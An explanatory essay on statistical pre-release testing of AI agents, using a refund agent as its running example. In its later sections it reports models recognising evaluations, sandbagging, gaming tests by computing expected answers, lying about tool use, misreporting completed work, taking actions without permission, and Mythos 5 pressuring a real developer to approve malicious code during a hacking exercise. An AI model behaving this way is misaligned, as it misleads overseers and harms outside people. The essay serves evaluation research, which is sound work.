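In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, propose a procedure for choosing tests. They suspect that AI systems often disappoint in use partly because developers tested them on "toy scenarios". First, people who know the work fill in a worksheet with six elements: the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of success. For the refund agent, the indirect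 users would include the finance staff, and the measures would include both wrongly refused and wrongly granted refunds.

A language model then expands each use case in three stages, and people review its work after each stage. It drafts titles and short descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally the full narrative and evaluation objective. Choong and colleagues used this process to turn six use cases from financial services, one of them internal call-centre support, into 107 scenarios. They prepared these for later evaluations, so the work doesn't yet show that such scenarios predict real performance better than simpler ones. The early reviews seem worthwhile anyway, since rejecting a silly title wastes much less work than rejecting a finished scenario.

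Realistic scenarios still have to appear in realistic proportions if the shop wants an accurate failure rate. Suppose gifts make up 2% of real refund conversations but 20% of the tests, because the testers expect trouble there. The raw failure rate will give gifts ten times too much weight. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each result by that type of conversation's share of real use divided by its share of the test, so a failure on a gift would count as a tenth of a failure. The correction works only if the shop knows both shares. It can reasonably estimate the share in real use from records of past conversations with human staff, although customers may write differently to an AI agent.

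### How many clean tests are enough

Assume for now that the test conversations are independent, that they are a random sample of what customers will send, and that the agent behaves in the test as it will in use. (A model that recognises a test may not.) If the agent's true rate of wrong refunds is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without a wrong refund is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

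$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. After 200 clean conversations, the bound is 1.5%, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000. Supporting the shop's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the agent's true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a clean run this long would happen at most one time in 20. The probability that the agent meets the claim isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

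The rule also shows which claims an existing benchmark can support. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this standard, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is more than large enough. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur finds that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small.

Even a good agent can fail a test that permits no failures. If the refund agent's true rate of wrong refunds is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the claimed limit, it has a 45% chance of paying at least one wrong refund in 30,000 conversations. The shop can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits a few failures. Each row below gives the same 95% assurance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

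| Wrong refunds allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |

The shop has to choose its row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 30,000 conversations, finds one wrong refund, and extends the test to 47,400 to try to pass under the second row. An agent exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of doing so rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again. If the shop instead changes the agent to prevent the mistake it found, it must restart the count with new conversations, because it has fitted the agent to the old ones.

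A test can also leave the claim unresolved, as in Srivastava's example of 25 attempts. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, makes "inconclusive" a formal verdict alongside pass and fail. In its worked example, 50 trials are too few to settle whether an agent succeeds at least 85% of the time.

Testing the model and the guardrail separately is a good way to reject a bad agent early, but it doesn't replace testing them together. Showing that the model proposes a wrong refund in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations takes 3,000 conversations without one. Showing that the guardrail blocks at least 90% of wrong refunds takes 29 planted ones, if it blocks them all, because a guardrail that blocked 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. Multiplying the two results gives at most 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations, with about a tenth of the testing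 needed to show that for the whole agent. But the multiplication again assumes that the model and the guardrail fail independently, and the combined result is less certain than 95% because either result could be wrong.

The shop might reasonably settle for a looser bound before release. At 50,000 conversations a day, it would have 30,000 with real customers in under 15 hours, so a cautious first release could tighten the bound quickly if staff check the outcomes. This makes sense for £30 refunds that the shop can afford to lose, but it would be a poor plan for an agent whose first serious failure could injure somebody.

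### When 30,000 tests are really 2,750

To get 30,000 conversations, the shop will probably write 300 scripts and have a language model produce 100 variants of each, changing the customer's name, tone, spelling and the item returned. Variants of a script resemble each other, so if the agent handles one correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-group correlation. At 0, the result on one variant is no guide to the others, and at 1, all the variants of a script pass or fail together. The same problem arises in education research, where students taught in one group tend to get similar results. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for a correlation $\rho$ and groups of size *m*:

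$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

With a correlation of 0.1 and 100 variants per script, the design effect is 10.9. Dividing the sample of 30,000 by this gives an effective sample of about 2,750, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 1 in 900. At the shop's volume, that would allow about 55 wrong refunds a day, but the finance director agreed to only 5.

Adding more variants of each script barely helps, because with 300 scripts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample can never exceed 3,000. With 10 variants per script, the shop would reach an effective sample of 30,000 by running 57,000 conversations from 5,700 scripts. Writing that many scripts is a lot of work but possible, especially if they come from past customer conversations.

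The correction depends on a correlation that the shop can't measure if every conversation passes, because there are no failures to show whether failures cluster. The shop has to take the figure from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious one. The design effect is also an approximation when failures are this rare, so "1 in 900" is better read as "around 1 in 1,000, and far from 1 in 10,000".

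Corrections this large occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores on three published tests with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times the naive one. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP was only about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

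Repeating identical scripts has the same limit. Repetition is worth doing because an agent may handle a request correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. But Miller shows that it removes only the randomness in the answers, not the randomness in which questions the testers picked. In an example where the questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance.

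### Who grades the tests

When a medical trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. In tests of the refund agent, thoroughness depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether each conversation ended in a wrong refund.

In practice the grader is usually a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in production or in pilots. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's headline finding is that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many use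 it. In a separate set of 20 case studies, 15 teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring.

Even a random sample of 31 would leave the 74% uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the researchers recruited this one largely through their own networks and events. Still, other surveys point the same way. Teams at Microsoft spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work, according to an earlier study that van der Maden and colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies for AlphaEval. In 70% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

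Much of this manual work consists of informal "vibe checks", in which practitioners try a few inputs and judge the results by feel. Van der Maden's group defends the practice as a sensible adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. Vibe checks are reasonable for finding out what goes wrong, but they can't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Reading the 30,000 conversations needed to support that claim would take one person 1,000 hours, at two minutes each.

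Some grading needs no judgement. If a script's author records the correct outcome, such as a refund of £24, a program can compare it with what the test payment system paid. This check fails when a simulated customer improvises. If she mentions halfway through that she has worn the shoes twice, the correct outcome changes, and a person or a model has to read the conversation to notice.

A model can do that reading if it has the transcript, the payment record, the policy and a list of specific questions to answer. Ritchie and colleagues graded their simulated shop this way, using detailed criteria written by people. A model used as a judge may have systematic biases, and if it comes from the same family as the agent, it may misread the policy in the same way. People disagree about what the criteria mean and change their standards as they read more examples. Among the teams that Pan and colleagues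 interviewed, all those that used a model as a judge also used people. Some teams had the model score its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

Testers should define failure before grading starts. The expected number of incidents depends on the definition, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures under three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish. The shop has to decide, for instance, whether a refund of £25 instead of £24 counts as wrong.

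### Measuring the grader's mistakes

Suppose the grader has a recall of 80%, so it misses 20% of wrong refunds. An agent that pays a wrong refund in 1 in 10,000 conversations will then appear to do so in only 1 in 12,500. To support the claim, the shop needs more clean tests:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.8 \times 0.0001} = 37{,}500$$

These still have to be independent. With both the 300 scripts and this grader, the 30,000 clean conversations give a bound of only about 1 in 730.

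To measure the grader's recall, the shop needs conversations whose correct grades it knows. Two members of staff grade each one separately and settle disagreements by checking the policy. The grader then sees the wrong refunds mixed with correct ones, without labels. If it catches 160 of 200 wrong refunds, its estimated recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 74%. A careful shop would use the lower figure and run about 40,500 tests. The shop has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the grader's model or instructions.

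Checking a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed doesn't work for failures this rare. At the claimed limit, 30,000 conversations contain about three wrong refunds, and the grader misses fewer than one of them on average. A random sample of 1,000 passed conversations would include a missed one only about once in 50 attempts. The known failures therefore have to come from outside this sample, ideally from earlier versions of the agent. If staff invent them, they may be more obvious than real mistakes and make the grader look better than it is.

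False alarms matter less here. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of correct conversations, staff have about 300 to reread, which takes 10 hours. So it is usually worth making the grader flag more conversations, even if it makes more mistakes.

### Failures that no test has shown yet

A team that finds and fixes failures also wants to know how likely the next conversation is to contain a new kind of failure. The team can use the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists can use for undiscovered species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If eight kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.8%.

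Teams usually check such figures repeatedly and stop when they like the result, which makes ordinary error bounds too optimistic. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model had found 538 kinds of failure. To show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, all with trusted grades.

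They also tested a cheaper arrangement, in which an imperfect grader does most of the grading and trusted grades for a random sample of sessions correct for its errors. This needed only 896 trusted grades, but 8,943 sessions. It would suit the shop, where running a conversation costs much less than having an expert read it. The method works only if every real failure has some chance of being selected for a trusted grade, even when the cheap grader passed the conversation.

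The experiment's 10% tolerance is a thousand times looser than the shop's limit on wrong refunds, and the failure labels came from a model, so the result is better evidence for the statistics than for the grading. The method is probably most useful for deciding when to stop exploring. If new kinds of failure are still turning up every few dozen conversations, the shop should keep fixing the agent, because a formal test of 30,000 conversations isn't worth running yet.

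## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

The calculation behind the shop's 30,000 test conversations is valid only if customers write the kind of messages the testers wrote and the agent responds to both in the same way. Either condition could fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

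### How a system passes and then fails

Test results can fail to predict behaviour in use, most simply because testers and customers write differently. A tester might describe one order in full sentences, while a customer might ask about two at once and get one of the order numbers wrong. The agent's surroundings can also change after the test. If the shop switches to a parcel carrier that records "left with neighbour" as a separate status, the agent might read it as "not delivered" and pay the customer.

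Some failures are too rare for testing to catch reliably. A failure that occurs in 1 in 200,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of appearing in 30,000 test conversations, but at 50,000 conversations a day in use, it will occur roughly every four days on average. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

A test can also fail to measure what people want. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent had the database calculate each expected answer.

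Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps here. The "requirement gap" is the difference between what people want and what they write down. In this case, nobody had specified that the database must keep whatever users give it. The "model gap" is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in production, where values aren't predictable. Fixing one gap doesn't necessarily fix the other. For example, if a returns policy has no rule for gifts, testing it with more realistic customers won't close that requirement gap.

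Good results on one kind of work are weak evidence of good results on another. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that an agent reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. Newer models break the rules of their tasks much less often overall, but incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

### How often firms see it happen

*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) summarises several surveys of businesses that the technology publication VentureBeat ran in 2026. Among firms that test before release, roughly 42% to 52% had shipped an AI agent or feature in the past 12 months that passed its tests and later failed in production.

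The individual surveys vary more than that range suggests. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports on the June survey of 157 respondents at companies with at least 100 staff. Half had seen a customer-facing failure after a passed test, and a quarter had seen more than one. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on the August survey of 140 respondents. Among those whose firms test before release, 61% had seen such a failure. In October the figure was 42%, but only about half of those failures had reached customers.

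The share with a customer-facing failure was 61% in August and perhaps 21% in October. The true rate is very unlikely to have fallen that far in two months, since both surveys covered the previous year. The gap is more likely due to differences in who answered or in how VentureBeat worded the question. Each survey used a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people with a failure to report may be more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

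The surveys also count the firms that had a failure rather than the number of failures. A firm with one failure in 200 releases counts the same as a firm whose only release failed, so the figures don't show how likely a tested release is to fail. A firm that never looks for failures will report none. The surveys show only that, among the firms that answered, it was common for a system to pass a test and then fail in use, and this would be true even if the share were 21%.

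Kota also found that 24% of October's respondents let agents push changes to production without human review, and that this group reported far more failures that their tests had missed. Human reviewers at other firms may be catching such failures, or the firms that skip review may release more often. Interest in skipping review seems to have fallen. Plumb reports that among respondents whose firms use autonomous agents, the share allowing some unreviewed changes, or building towards doing so within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

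### Models that recognise a test

The highest recent figure for evaluation awareness comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that in one test the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives the 96% figure and describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening.

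Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, because it uses a narrower measure. In the company's audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Three earlier Anthropic models scored between 32% and 36%, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an older figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, but this counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it was being tested. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures therefore measure different things and don't show a trend. The rise from 32%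 to 43% is better evidence of one, since both figures come from the same measure.

None of these figures is a rate of misbehaviour, because a model can decide that it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance", and is right to ask in which direction and by how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about either.

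The refund agent shows why. Suppose it treats 96% of test conversations as tests, but only 5% of real ones. Suppose also that it pays a wrong refund in 1 in 50,000 conversations when it thinks it is being tested, and in 1 in 1,000 otherwise. The rates in testing and in use are then:

$$0.96 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} + 0.04 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{17{,}000}$$

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

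The agent meets the shop's limit of 1 in 10,000 in testing, then pays about 48 wrong refunds a day in use. But if its error rate is the same whether or not it suspects a test, the 96% does no harm.

For a refund agent the difference is probably much smaller than in this example. A model that misreads the returns policy hasn't detected its mistake, so recognising a test is unlikely to prevent it, though the model might check its work more carefully. Recognising a test matters more for behaviour the model could avoid, such as claiming to have looked up an order when it hasn't. The shop could test for this by running the same past conversations twice, once with obvious signs of a test (a customer called Test User, order number 12345) and once without, and comparing how often the agent skips the lookup. Wrong refunds are too rare to compare this way without a huge number of runs.

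### When the model thinks real people are simulated

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

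Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. This seems right, because a model in use can mistake real people for simulated ones and behave the same way. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

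According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens tests of behaviour as evidence. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has made its tests more realistic, for instance by starting scenarios from real internal transcripts, but doesn't regard that as enough. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, goes further, arguing that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim.

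### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If made-up tests are the trouble, one answer is to build the test out of real use. OpenAI published a way of doing this in June 2026, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, each with everything that came before it.
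2. Remove the old model's reply and all later messages, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds with an automated grader, and fix both the grader's instructions and the resulting forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step is unusual because most test reports contain no predictions that later events could prove wrong. A forecast of 25 failures per 100,000 replies could turn out to be far too high or too low.

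The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. It forecast three releases. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they filed a forecast on 6 March, before release, then improved the simulation after release and filed a new forecast on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the April forecast, which was the main one, was blind to the results, but it came too late to inform the decision to release.

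### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared Deployment Simulation's forecasts with those from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

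Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for Challenging Prompts, and only four of the 13 comparisons come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because those prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so could not indicate a direction of change. Without the ties, the simulation has a smaller lead, with 9 correct out of 10 against 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

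OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but the worst errors were far larger. The table shows four of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
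|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools roughly tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The last row shows the worst forecast, which was off by a factor of 21. It concerns calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so anyone relying on the forecast would have been falsely reassured.

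A much simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment Simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most, which is fair, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only for those. For now, it is probably sensible to investigate when the simulation forecasts a large increase, and to be more cautious about taking reassurance from a forecast decrease.

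The comparison of rates with Challenging Prompts is also uncertain. The simulation's estimates were closer on 6 of 9 behaviours, but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in Challenging Prompts after seeing the outcomes. The correction strengthened that method, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

To find where the errors came from, they also had GPT-5.4 answer its own conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the biggest errors, and with a perfect simulation the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The main suspected cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product. The team has since fixed this, but will need a forecast for a later release to measure how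 much the fix helped.

Changes in what users ask seem to have mattered less. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation, but it is still a reason to use the most recent conversations available.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release, but this was a retrospective check on a fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show how many subtler ones the search would miss.

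### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

The study's most encouraging results concern evaluation awareness. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests. In most of the real conversations it mistook for evaluations, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

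Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developers didn't intend), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

GPT-5.2 is an old model by now, and a newer one might notice differences that it missed. But the method gives the new model much less to notice than a better disguise would, because almost everything the model sees before it replies really happened.

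### Rare failures, tools and private data

A replay can find only what happens in the conversations it replays. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming and other targeted tests remain necessary for rare, severe failures. The shop's limit of 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations is well within range, but a trick that works once in 10 million conversations is too rare for the method to measure.

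Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they take actions. If the shop replayed last month's conversations with its payment tool connected, the new agent would pay last month's refunds again. To avoid this, OpenAI has a second language model simulate each tool's response. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

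To check the realism, the test showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Guessing would give 50%. However, the simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect differences that this one missed. The shop has an easier job because its agent uses only a few tools. It can connect the agent to a dated copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no money.

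The method also regenerates only one reply at a time. OpenAI's early experiments with longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement, but those concerned ordinary chat. Someone trying to cheat a refund agent will change tactics after each refusal, and a single regenerated reply can't show how the agent would handle those changes. For its first release, the shop has only conversations with human staff to replay, since there was no earlier agent.

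To protect privacy, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached, so the forecasts are most reliable for the traffic that remained. The shop's agent needs a customer's order history to decide on a refund, and deleting that history would change the right answer. The shop would therefore have to replace names and addresses with invented ones and keep the dates and amounts.

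### What outsiders can do without the data

Only the developer holds its users' conversations, so a regulator or an independent tester can't repeat the exercise. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their anonymised chats be released. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

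Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data (where the median was 1.5). They were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

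A tester with no special access can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a chatbot. It is less clear whether this works for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and the study checked its forecasts only against ChatGPT's traffic. It would hardly work for a refund agent, because WildChat has no order lookups or payments, so an outside assessor would need the shop's own records.

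## Releasing in stages, where testing and operation overlap

The shop will never have complete evidence before launch. Its 30,000 test conversations may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number would, and a forecast from replayed conversations can be badly wrong. Someone still has to decide whether to release the agent to everyone, restrict it to some users or tasks, delay it while others fix faults or gather evidence, or abandon it. The finance director is a sensible person to make this decision for the refund agent, because the engineers who built it naturally want to see it in use.

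### Who decides, and against what threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The advisory group therefore can't block a release by itself.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, unless further measures bring the risk down. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. These conditions resemble the invalidation conditions that the shop attaches to its own evidence. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the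 original reasoning. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. That review is weaker than an expiry date because OpenAI can leave a report as it is if, for instance, the model's abilities haven't materially changed.

Unclear test results count against the model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, then launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with restrictions. The shop could adopt a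 similar rule and allow at most a small release while a test result is unresolved.

Developers set their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that the policies share, such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each policy is distinct. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common threshold to judge them by.

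Governments sometimes intervene in how a model is released. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Holmberg (2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch by some weeks, to 9 July.

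### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better, completed more difficult tasks unaided and was less "lazy" when it met an obstacle.

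Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. The refund agent could face the same trade-off. It will annoy customers if it gives up whenever it can't find an order, but it may refund the wrong order if it never gives up. An average over all tests could hide a decline in one property, such as honesty, if another, such as writing, improved. So the shop needs a separate threshold for each property it cares about.

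It is less clear whether OpenAI delayed the model or abandoned it. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its standards.

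The Journal's report gives no scores or thresholds, so readers can't tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful to it, which suggests that the tests did influence its decision. But AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that week, and the industry was under pressure to show restraint.

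One stopped release also doesn't show how many unsafe models pass testing. GPT-6 Astra passed, and in OpenAI's tests it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit security restrictions. But the UK's AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both findings may be correct, but in that case the release decision depends on which tests the developer counts.

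### Shadow running, small shares and limited access

In a staged release, the system is first used for only a few users or tasks, and access widens as evidence accumulates. The most cautious form is shadow running, in which the new system works unseen beside the old one. The shop's staff would answer customers as usual while the agent received the same messages and proposed refunds that nobody paid. Reviewers would mainly read the cases where the agent and the staff disagreed, although this would miss any mistake that both made. Customers would be replying to the staff, so shadow running, like Deployment Simulation, can't show how a conversation would go if the agent were conducting it.

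To find that out, the shop has to let the agent answer some customers. It might send a random 5% of customers to the agent and the rest to staff. Each customer should stay in the same group for every conversation, because otherwise a fraudster whom staff turned away could keep opening new chats until one reached the agent.

A developer can also choose who uses a model first. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

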